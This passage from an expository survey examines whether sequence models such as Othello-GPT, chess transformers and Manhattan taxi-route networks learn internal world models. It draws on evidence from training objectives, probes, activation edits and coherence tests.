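The same problem affects training, because tracking a state that rarely changes the next token does little to reduce a network's loss. In Sutskever's example of the detective novel, suppose there are five suspects and the network goes from giving each an equal probability to being certain of the right one. Its loss on the culprit's name falls by ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is an improvement of 0.000016 nats per token. The real incentive is probably larger, though nobody knows by how much, because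 a network that tracks motives and alibis will also predict many other sentences better, in this novel and in others. The lowest possible loss on ordinary text is also unknown, so there is no direct way to measure how close a language model has come to it.

*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) reports a case where next-token prediction seems to have given a network too little incentive to represent a hidden variable. In one artificial environment, a hidden number determined how strongly each value of a signal depended on the value before it. A network could have worked out this number from the history, and Vakalis calculated that doing so would reduce the next-token loss by about 0.3%. Her probes didn't find the number in a network trained only to predict tokens. When she added a second output that had to predict the number itself, with the same data and the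 same amount of training, the network learned to represent it, so it was capable of doing so. Vakalis describes this analysis as exploratory and limits it to that environment.

### Whether the state takes a compact form

Even a perfect predictor might not store a state that it updates token by token. A recurrent network has to, because everything it will need later must fit into the fixed-size vector it passes from each token to the next. A transformer keeps the activations for all earlier tokens and can use them at any later step. In the column game, it could recount the discs before every move. The count would still be an abstraction, since it ignores the order of the moves, but the transformer wouldn't need a rule for getting from one state to the next.

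Perfect prediction doesn't require a network to represent belief states in one particular form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose parameters were set by hand so that it perfectly predicted the process with two random bits and a third that depends on them, yet its belief states weren't linearly readable. Trained networks therefore represent belief states linearly because gradient descent finds such solutions, and this doesn't follow from the need to predict well.

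Several groups have responded by changing the training objective. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training puts no pressure on a transformer to compress the past, because attention can look up past tokens. In their method, NextLat, a small extra network predicts the transformer's next hidden state (its final-layer vector) from the current hidden state and the next token. Training also adjusts the transformer to make its hidden states predictable in this way.

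If a transformer perfectly predicts the next token, and an extra network perfectly predicts the next hidden state from the current hidden state and the next token, then each hidden state provably contains all the information in the earlier tokens that is relevant to predicting later ones. This is because one can generate text from a single hidden state h. The transformer's output layer turns h into probabilities for the next token. After one picks a token, the extra network computes the next hidden state from h and that token, and the process repeats. The distribution over all future text can therefore be computed from h without looking at the earlier tokens again.

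Teoh and colleagues compared NextLat with ordinary next-token training on taxi routes through Manhattan. Both networks always chose legal turns on routes like those in training. When random detours replaced 75% of their choices on new routes, the ordinary network still completed 85% of the routes and NextLat completed 95%. NextLat's hidden states also varied along fewer dimensions, effectively 53 compared with 160 for the ordinary network. On a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1% to 54.8% when the extra network looked one step ahead, and to 58.7% with eight steps.

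The benefits for language were much smaller. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, while next-token prediction got slightly worse. Either ordinary training already produces most of what is needed for those tests, or the tests don't depend much on compact states. Teoh and colleagues suggest that larger models might benefit more.

Another approach is to train the network to predict several tokens ahead. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, find that this makes the network's internal states more similar for histories that lead to the same future, as a compact state requires. But the network can also learn transitions that don't exist. The researchers trained a simple linear model on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. When it had to predict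 two steps ahead, it also strengthened a step from A to D that never occurred in the data. Because both C and D lead to E, the two-step target didn't distinguish between reaching E through C and through D.

To discourage such shortcuts, they added a penalty that keeps the predicted internal states close to the states the model later reaches. On small street networks, they measured how similar the model's internal states were for routes with the same destination and the same next junction, where 1 means the states point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.22 with ordinary training, 0.32 when the model predicted four tokens ahead, and 0.38 when it predicted four tokens ahead and was trained with the penalty.

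Ordinary prediction can therefore produce compact states, as it did with the grid walkers, but it doesn't guarantee them. The gains from the new objectives are evidence that standard training left room for improvement, but they don't show that networks trained the standard way lack internal states.

### Agents that pursue goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a theorem with a stronger conclusion for systems that act. They show that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned the transition function of its environment. The theorem assumes that the environment has fixed transition probabilities and finitely many states, which the agent can see in full. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a repair robot might have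 to carry out a series of repairs, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. For every goal in the range, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

The proof shows how to extract the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with an unknown probability. One can ask the robot to choose between getting the door to open at most three times in ten pushes and getting it to open more than three times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. By varying the threshold and noting where the robot switches goals, one can estimate how often the door opens.

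If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the error has an upper limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.75 when n = 2, which is too high to be useful. It falls to 0.075 when n = 101 and to 0.024 when n = 1,001. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate models, though they may still be badly wrong about rare transitions. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

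The theorem doesn't directly apply to a passive next-token predictor, which chooses no actions and pursues no goals. Text doesn't display the state of the world it describes. If the tokens were complete states and actions, no theorem would be necessary, because an accurate predictor of the next state would already be a transition function. The same paper also shows that when an agent's goals concern only the immediate outcome of its next action, nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from its choices, even if the agent is optimal. A next-token predictor isn't that kind of agent, since it outputs probabilities instead of choosing, but the result shows that success at one step doesn't always require a model of the environment.

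*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims the same conclusion for harder settings, including those where the agent sees only part of its environment. That is closer to a language model's situation, but the claim is still about general agents. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps makes a language model more like one. But to meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem, the model would need to perform reliably across a range of goals in the same environment, which is different from doing well on a set of mathematical problems. Richens and colleagues also state that their theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

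### Modelling without understanding

People often take a world model as a sign of understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, object that a system could track the states of something and how they change without understanding it. They don't deny that AI systems can understand things.

One of Gupta and Pruthi's examples is Douglas Hofstadter's computer made of dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641 and starts the chain. One domino will fall only if the machine finds a divisor, and it stays standing. With a model that tracks every domino, we can explain this by pointing out that its neighbours didn't fall either, nor did theirs, and so on, but the explanation that matters is that 641 is prime. One could add "641 is prime" to the model as a further state, but Gupta and Pruthi reply that if a world model may contain any abstract concept, the idea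 explains less and becomes harder to refute.

Defining a state as a class of histories partly answers them. If the only thing to predict is whether that domino will fall, all prime inputs, such as 641 and 643, have the same future. The definition therefore yields the states "prime" and "not prime" without anyone having to add them. However, a network could carry this one piece of information, perhaps from a memorised list of primes, without representing divisors. It could then predict whether the domino will fall but not explain why.

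Mathematical proofs raise a similar problem. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof don't feel they understand it until they see why the steps come in that order. A model that tracks which statements follow from which can check a proof, but Gupta and Pruthi argue that it can't identify the key idea or why anyone would have thought of it. They make the same point about Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Following Karl Popper, they hold that to understand the theory, someone who can picture the jumps must also know that Bohr wanted to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. This is a good reason not to equate simulating the atom with understanding the theory. The requirement is less of an obstacle for a system trained on text, because books about Bohr describe the problem he was trying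 to solve as well as the orbits, and a predictor of those books would have to represent both.

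## Information that is present and information that is used: Othello and chess

In a board game, the moves played determine the position, so researchers can compare a network's internal states with the true board after every move. They can also change those states and see whether the network's predictions change to match. Most of this research concerns one small network trained on Othello.

### A network that never saw a board

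In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

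Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares that players can fill, but the tokens didn't indicate which squares were next to each other. The network received no rules, no board and no information about colours. In games it hadn't trained on, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

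To test whether the network was reproducing memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and retrained the network on the rest. The error rate was 0.02%, so the network can't have been retrieving whole transcripts. They acknowledge that some of the test positions could still have appeared in the training data through other sequences of moves. But to benefit from that, the network would have had to recognise that an unfamiliar sequence led to a familiar position, which already requires something like a record of the board.

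### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. To probe Othello-GPT for the contents of one square, researchers take four steps:

1. They run the network on many partial games and record the 512 numbers in the residual stream after a chosen layer, at the position of the latest move.
2. They label each recording with the true contents of the square, which an ordinary program can work out from the moves.
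3. They train a classifier to predict the label from the 512 numbers, without changing the network itself.
4. They test the classifier on recordings that it hasn't trained on.

If the classifier does well, the activations contain enough information to determine what is on the square. But so does the list of moves. If the activations were only a compressed copy of that list, a powerful enough classifier could decode the moves and work out the board from them perfectly, even though the network had never computed it.

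A linear probe makes this much less likely. It calculates a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total, a procedure too simple to play through a game. Researchers also train the same probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. The copy preserves some information about the moves, so the probe's score on it indicates how much a probe can extract without the network's training. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check in 2019, the control task, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. If it learns them about as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

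Li and colleagues labelled squares as black, white or empty. Their linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about half the time. Probes with one hidden layer, which can combine the network's activations in more complicated ways, got only 1.7% wrong after the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network.

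In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Melanie Mitchell recalls that this result impressed prominent researchers, including Chris Olah of Anthropic and Andrew Ng. It did not impress her, because the non-linear probe might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. The comparison with the untrained network partly answers this worry, because a probe that could reconstruct the board from information about the moves, however it was arranged, should have done better on that network. Still, training might have made that information easier for the probe to use without turning it into a representation of the board.

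### Mine, yours or empty

The linear probes had failed because they labelled squares as black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. With these labels, linear probes on the last layer of the same network classified 99.5% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% with the original labels.

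A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose the activations contain a number m, which is +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose they also contain a number t, which is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is then black whenever m and t have the same sign. A linear probe for colour needs a score am + bt + c that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc can be black in two ways, m = t = +1 and m = t = −1, and the scores for these add up to 2c. The scores for the two ways it can be white also add up to 2c. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of a, b and c works.

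A probe with a hidden layer can compare the two signs, and the non-linear probes of 2022 probably did this. If so, Mitchell's suspicion was right about only a small part of the work. The probe converted "mine" into "black", but the network had already computed who owned the disc, which is much harder. Mitchell writes that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the 2023 result.

Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" instead of by colour is also an abstraction. If one swaps the colours of all the discs and gives the turn to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. A network that represents "mine" and "yours" can therefore use one version of the rule for both players' turns, while a network that represents colours needs a separate version for each. Nobody designed Othello-GPT to drop this difference, which doesn't matter for predicting legal moves, but it does.

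It is easy to compute which squares are empty because, apart from the four in the centre, a square is empty exactly when its token hasn't appeared in the transcript. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the attention step of the first layer. Ownership takes longer to compute because it depends on which discs later moves flipped.

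### Editing the internal board

A network could represent the board accurately without using that representation to make its predictions. To test for this, researchers deliberately change the network's activations, which is called an intervention, and compare the new predictions with those they would expect if the network used the representation.

Suppose black opens with E3. This traps the white disc on E4, which turns black. White has one disc left, on D5, and three legal moves: D3, F3 and F5. A researcher now changes the network's activations so that the probe reads E4 as white again. On this edited board, white's legal moves are C4, D3, E2, E6 and F5. F3 is no longer legal because it relied on trapping a black disc on E4. C4, E2 and E6 are now legal because each traps a black disc between the new disc and the white one on E4. If the network uses the internal board to predict moves, it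 should now predict these five. It can't have learned them from a game that reached this position, because no legal game does.

Li and colleagues made such edits in 2,000 positions. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then counted as errors any legal moves missing from the network's top predictions and any illegal moves among them. On edited boards that legal play could reach, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were judged against the same boards. On edited boards that legal play could never reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

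Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with addition. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they used the "empty" direction to erase a disc, 0.02 errors per position remained.

These results show much more than a probe can, because the changes in the output are so specific. Damage to a network's activations could easily make its predictions worse, but would hardly ever produce the exact set of moves that are legal on a different board. By Harding's criteria, the internal board carries information about the game and the network uses it. Editing the board also shows how the network can misrepresent a position and then predict moves that would be legal if the misrepresentation were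 true.

However, the network may not rely on the board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from around move 30, they could sometimes read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as games went on. Late in a game, few squares are empty and a large share of them are legal moves, so a shortcut that ignores most of the board could often succeed. But edits to the board still worked well in the endgame, leaving 0.11 errors per position. The network probably uses both the board and some shortcuts.

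### When an edit fails, and when it succeeds for the wrong reason

In one case, Li and colleagues flipped a disc on the network's internal board after the fifth layer, and the network had flipped it back by the sixth. Later layers still had access to information from earlier moves, which the edit hadn't changed. The edit lasted only when the researchers repeated it at the following layers. If they had edited only one layer, they might have concluded that the network doesn't use its internal board.

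In other networks, probes can read the board, but editing it changes little. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites a finding that linear probes can recover the board even from a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) reports that edits have little effect in such shallow networks and in the late layers of deeper ones, where the network has already computed its moves from the board.

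Brodjian and colleagues then altered the rules of Othello to see what makes a board editable. In one change, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, without trapping anything. In another, trapped discs keep their colour. The researchers trained a separate network on each combination of rules, with the same design and amount of training, and edited each network in two ways. One method moved the activations along directions found by probes, as in the earlier studies. The other used an inverse map, a small network that takes a board as input and produces a full set of activations to write into one layer.

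The table gives the accuracy of linear probes as the share of errors they avoid compared with always guessing the most common contents of each square. Edit scores run from −1, where the predicted moves still fit the original board, to +1, where they fit the edited one.

| Rules | Probe on the list of moves | Probe on the trained network | Best edit using a probe | Edit using an inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
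| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Place next to own disc, with flipping | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Place next to own disc, no flipping | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The probes do well in every row, but the edits work reliably only in standard Othello. With standard placement and no flipping, each square always receives the same colour, so every game fills in the same chequerboard in a different order. A network can therefore predict the legal moves from which squares are occupied, without representing colour separately. A probe can still read the colours perfectly, even from an untrained network, but editing this colour information has no effect on the predictions.

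The third row is harder to interpret because the legal moves in that game do depend on the colours of the discs, yet no edit reached the researchers' threshold for success. When they fitted the inverse map to positions after a single move number instead of the whole game, its score rose to +0.86. The network could therefore use a board, and the earlier edits had failed because the tools didn't match how the network stored it. So a failed edit is weak evidence that a network doesn't use the information.

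A successful edit can also mislead. Brodjian and colleagues built a second environment, in which two discs glide across a plane and the network receives only a one-dimensional strip of 128 pixels. Linear probes recovered the discs' positions and speeds fairly well (R² = 0.87), but moving the activations along the probes' directions barely affected the predicted picture. The inverse map did work, with a score of +0.59, but only at layers where the network had already partly computed the next picture. The map had probably learned to supply a rough version of that picture, so it could work even if the network didn't store positions on the plane in some form that the probes had missed.

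Brodjian and colleagues attribute these differences to what the best predictor has to remember, which may be less than the full board. To test this, they changed the viewpoint from one picture to the next, so the network had to prepare for any viewpoint before it knew which one would follow. In a version with eight pixels, the best probe-based edit of the discs' positions improved from +0.21 to +0.55.

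### A board assembled from local rules

None of these experiments shows how Othello-GPT computes its board. In mid-2024, a group of student researchers examined individual neurons and proposed that the network combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Mitchell's essay gives the example of a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied.

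These four squares lie in a straight line from the edge of the board. The rule is correct if the discs on B4 and C4 belonged to the opponent and the disc on D4 belonged to the player who has just moved. The move to A4 trapped the two discs in between, so the discs on B4, C4 and D4 now all belong to that player, and it is the other player's turn. The rule fails if B4 already belonged to the player who moved to A4, C4 belonged to the opponent, and the move was legal because of another line. Nothing on this line flips, but the rule still changes the owner of C4, and other neurons have to outweigh the error. Each rule is a heuristic, much like those that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic. This one applies only to its own squares, whereas the actual rule of Othello is the same on every line of the board.

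The students thought that a collection of such rules best explained how the network decides who owns each disc, but they couldn't rule out that it also contains a more compact algorithm. Mitchell notes that, as far as she knew, nobody had peer-reviewed their report. She argues that if the students are right, Othello-GPT has something closer to Ptolemy's epicycles than to an orrery. She thinks a world model must be causal, abstract and efficient to use. She accepts that the edits show a causal role, but thinks that a mass of local rules is neither abstract nor efficient. She says the rules are tied to this version of Othello and couldn't easily be adapted to a 10 × 10 board.

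One could still call the network's representation of the board a world model, however the network computes it. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) define a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. This definition does not depend on how the representation came about, so Othello-GPT meets it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also says that the network has an internal model of the board and has internalised some regularities in the rules.

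The two sides are partly talking about different things. The board is abstract, since it merges all the transcripts that lead to the same position with the same player to move. The network can also use it efficiently, because later layers can read a disc's owner from a single direction. Mitchell's criticism applies better to the rules that produce the board, each of which covers few cases. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the weaker sense of the term, but the evidence is more mixed for the stronger sense, which also covers how the board changes. The network does represent some changes as well as positions. Nanda and colleagues found directions for the discs that the latest move had flipped, and when they cancelled such a flip in the activations, the network's predictions largely followed, with 0.49 errors instead of 1.69.

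Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time, because the finished board appears in the later layers and isn't available to the early layers when the next move arrives. Nanda and colleagues point out that applying the changes in sequence would take about one layer per move, or up to 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. It therefore has to work out much of the board in parallel, and any parallel method is likely to look like many local checks. Similarly, if engineers implemented a short disc-flipping program as a separate circuit for each line of the board, someone who examined the circuits one by one would see many local rules.

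The decisive question would then be whether a short description generates all the rules. The students' example counts against this, because the rule for A4 doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere and sometimes gives the wrong answer. But there is some order among the neurons. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Singh and colleagues described each neuron by a decision tree and found those for trapping discs concentrated in layers 5 and 6. Nobody has yet written down the complete set of rules, so its description length is unknown.

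Cao and colleagues also found that Othello-GPT is less accurate than its top predictions suggest. The total probability it assigns to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Local rules that cancel each other imperfectly could explain this, but so could late shortcuts. Cao and colleagues then fed the network illegal moves and found that linear probes could distinguish them from legal ones and identify which rule a move had broken. They didn't test whether the network uses this information.

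### Other rules and other names for the squares

Mitchell's 10 × 10 board is a hypothetical example. Othello-GPT couldn't play on it without further training, because it has no tokens for the 36 extra squares. A fair test would therefore measure how much further training it needed. Experiments with altered rules on the usual board give a partial idea of how far its representations extend.

Chawla and colleagues trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on pairs of games, with 20 million transcripts of each game. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line, so if black traps three white discs, the middle one stays white. In another, a player can move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear. The networks mostly used a shared internal board for both games instead of a separate one for each. Directions that linear probes had found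 for standard Othello worked nearly as well as a variant's own directions for editing the internal board in that variant.

The same sequence of moves can be legal in two games and leave different discs on the board. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the network's middle layers that tracks which game is in progress. They could make the network apply either game's rules to the same opening by changing the state of this mechanism. The network's representation of the board is thus partly separate from the rules, since it can be used with both sets.

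In a further experiment, the two games had the same rules, but one used scrambled tokens, so a token that meant one square in the standard game meant another in the scrambled game. The directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" in the two games at first seemed unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the researchers rotated one set of directions as a whole to fit the other, the similarity rose to 0.98. Fitting random directions in the same way gave only 0.68. When they ran the network on a standard transcript and rotated its activations at any layer except the last, it predicted the right next moves in the scrambled tokens.

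The internal board therefore doesn't depend on what the squares are called. This answers part of Mitchell's objection, because ignoring irrelevant differences in names is a form of abstraction. But the network had trained on 20 million games in each vocabulary, so it could have learned each one from scratch. The experiment shows that training led the network to represent both games in the same form, but it doesn't show that a network that knows one could quickly learn the other.

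Networks with different designs might also form similar representations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to much larger ones such as Mistral and Qwen2.5, with and without previous training on language. Previous training on language often made the models slower to learn from small numbers of games. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them made illegal next moves less than 0.1% of the time. But when they had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of their answers were wrong. Two independent predictions with an error rate of 0.1% each would produce a wrong answer only about 0.2% of the time, so testing single moves had failed to reveal a weakness.

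To avoid the problems of probes, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with each other. They looked for a linear map from one model's internal states to another's, in some cases without specifying which states corresponded. After alignment, the average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than earlier studies provided.

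That seems too strong. The comparison used six models trained on only 20,000 games. After that many random games, they still made illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so what they shared wasn't an accurate grasp of the rules. Two models can also resemble each other because both track the moves played or the stage of the game. Unlike the edits to Othello-GPT, the alignment doesn't show that any of the models uses a representation of the board.

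### Chess and games between people

Researchers trained language models on chess before Othello. Li and colleagues credit a 2021 study by Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues, whose model learned from chess transcripts to predict legal moves with high accuracy. It also seemed to track the board, but the researchers judged this from its moves and didn't examine its activations. In 2024, Adam Karvonen examined the activations of a chess network. Brodjian and colleagues report that when he edited the network's internal board, it made moves that were legal on the edited board, as Othello-GPT had. These networks trained only on games, whereas chatbots learn chess as one topic among many and sometimes make illegal moves.

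Karvonen also found that a network trained on chess games estimates the skill of the players. The moves determine the position exactly, but they give only uncertain evidence of skill, and no rule of chess depends on it. Skill helps with prediction because a weak player is more likely to overlook a threatened queen, and a player who has already made several blunders will probably make more. Games of random moves contain no evidence of skill. The finding supports Sutskever's claim that a predictor learns about the people who produced a text as well as its subject, at least for a trait that strongly affects what comes next.

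Altered games can also show whether a chess network has learned rules or only familiar positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained a transformer to imitate chess moves and tested it on unusual positions and on two variants. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, and in Horde, White has only pawns. The tests distinguish making legal moves in unfamiliar positions from changing strategy when familiar plans no longer work, two abilities that ordinary games mix together. A network could have the first without the second, since a knight moves the same way wherever it starts, while a good opening may depend on the usual arrangement of the pieces.

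Li and colleagues also trained a second version of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 games between people, from tournaments and online play. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even non-linear probes got at least 9.4% of squares wrong. They then flipped one square at a time on each network's internal board and measured how much this changed the probability of its preferred move. The squares that mattered in the version trained on random games were almost exactly those that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered in the version trained on human games, as one would expect if it was predicting good moves and not just legal ones.

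Vafa and colleagues, as summarised by Cao and colleagues, found a more serious difference between the two versions. When two openings led to the same board, the version trained on human games could predict a move after one but not after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games didn't have these problems. Random play covers a far wider range of positions than expert play, and there were well over a hundred times as many random games, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the range of positions or the number of games made the difference.

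## Whether a learned model is coherent: street maps and planetary orbits

A learned model is coherent if its answers all fit one consistent set of states and transitions. Vafa and colleagues found that the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games was incoherent by this standard, using two tests that compare which continuations a network allows after different histories. They applied the same tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan, and those results are still in dispute.

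### Two tests on a street with four junctions

A simple example is a street with junctions numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. A taxi can drive in either direction, so a route is a list of moves, each E or W. The only legal move is E at junction 1 and W at junction 4, and both moves are legal at junctions 2 and 3.

The compression test compares two routes that end in the same state. From junction 1, "E, E, W" and "E, W, E" both lead to junction 2, so a coherent model should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test compares routes that end in different states. From junction 1, "E" leads to junction 2 and "E, E" leads to junction 3. Both junctions allow the same next moves, but the taxi can continue with "E, E" only from junction 2, so a coherent model should allow that continuation after the first route and reject it after the second.

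A predictor that starts with E and then always reverses the last move never makes an illegal move, because a taxi on this street can always go back the way it came. Yet the predictor contains no information about where the taxi is. It fails the compression test because it continues with E after "E, E, W" and with W after "E, W, E". It also fails the distinction test because it continues with "W, E, W" after both "E" and "E, E", and never allows "E, E" as a continuation.

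To score a real network, Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every token in it a probability above 1%. For compression, they sample 30 continuations after one route and check whether the network also allows them after the other. If it rejects any of them, that pair of routes scores 0. For distinction, they take the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other, such as "E, E" for junctions 2 and 3. Recall is the share of these that the network allows after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are real.

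### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. Every training sequence lists the origin, the destination, the moves and an end token, but not the junctions in between. A state is the taxi's current junction paired with its destination, so there are about 21 million states.

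The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of route. One set contained 2.9 million shortest paths between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Another contained 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, for which the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic. The last contained 91 million random walks, which don't head straight for the destination. On new pairs of origins and destinations, between 96% and 99% of the transformers' routes were valid. The transformer trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

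The table gives the results of the two tests, along with two older measures: how often the network's top prediction is legal, and how often a linear probe on its last layer identifies the current junction. A perfect score is 1.

| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe for current junction | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
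| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it failed half of the compression tests. When the researchers compared continuations of only one move, its compression score was perfect. The full test is strict because 30 continuations of 70 moves contain 2,100 moves in total. If each move had an independent one-in-3,000 chance of causing a violation, about half of all pairs would fail. A score of 0.50 could therefore mean that the network often fails to treat two routes to the same state as equivalent, or that it nearly always does so but occasionally makes an error much later in a continuation.

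Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the networks' routes by generating routes between 6,400 pairs of junctions and fitting streets to them. Their program kept the real junctions and used real streets wherever it could. When a route included an illegal move, the program added the false street that allowed the longest stretch of the remaining route. For the random-walk network, the resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to true routes at the same rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't isolated slips in writing down single moves. But the network's map could still have been correct, because a network that occasionally tracked its position incorrectly on a correct map would also make errors that depend on each other.

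Vafa and colleagues then forced the networks to take detours. When they replaced 1% of the moves made by the network trained on shortest paths with random legal moves, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% of its routes when half of its moves were random, but 51% when 75% of its moves were replaced with the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability. The researchers concluded that even this network was very far from recovering the street map.

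They found the same pattern in language models of the time. Given enough statements about where three people were sitting, GPT-4 always worked out the arrangement. But when two sets of statements allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible, and its compression score was 0.21.

### A map inside the network

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the random-walk network, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. For each junction, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average for all junctions, which gave a direction in activation space for that junction. They identified the taxi's position on new rides by finding the junction whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method correctly identified 99.6% of the 4,497 junctions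 in the test on at least 90% of visits to each.

The linear probe of 2024 had already found that the taxi's position could be read from the network's activations, so the more important question is whether the network uses it. Suppose a taxi has just reached junction X, one move from its goal, and must go north. From another junction, T, the goal is also one move away, but to the west. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the activation direction for X and added the one for T. If the network uses its internal position, it should now choose west. It chose the right move for T in 93% of 200 such cases, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% when they used the activation directions for random junctions.

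A map also has to represent which junctions the streets connect. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for one junction to the activations, gave the network a move, and measured which junction's direction grew most. The correct next junction's direction grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. They also trained linear probes on activations from ordinary rides to predict which junction each legal move would lead to. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at junctions they hadn't been trained on.

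Beckmann and colleagues call the map "highly faithful", which fits the junctions better than the streets. Nearly a quarter of the streets failed the stricter test. The test itself may have caused some of these failures, because it gives the network an artificial history with only one earlier position. In a smaller network, scores on this test fell late in training even as probes read the connections more accurately. The researchers therefore treat success on the test as good evidence that a network represents a street, and failure as inconclusive.

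This transformer works out the taxi's position mainly from the positions it has already computed, rather than from the full list of moves each time. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, the researchers could identify the current junction 99.8% of the time. This fell to 14.8% when they removed position information from the activations for earlier moves, but only to 99.0% when they removed information about the moves themselves. When they removed position information for all but the six most recent positions, it was 91.7%. The network thus keeps a running estimate of the state, as a world model in the stronger sense should.

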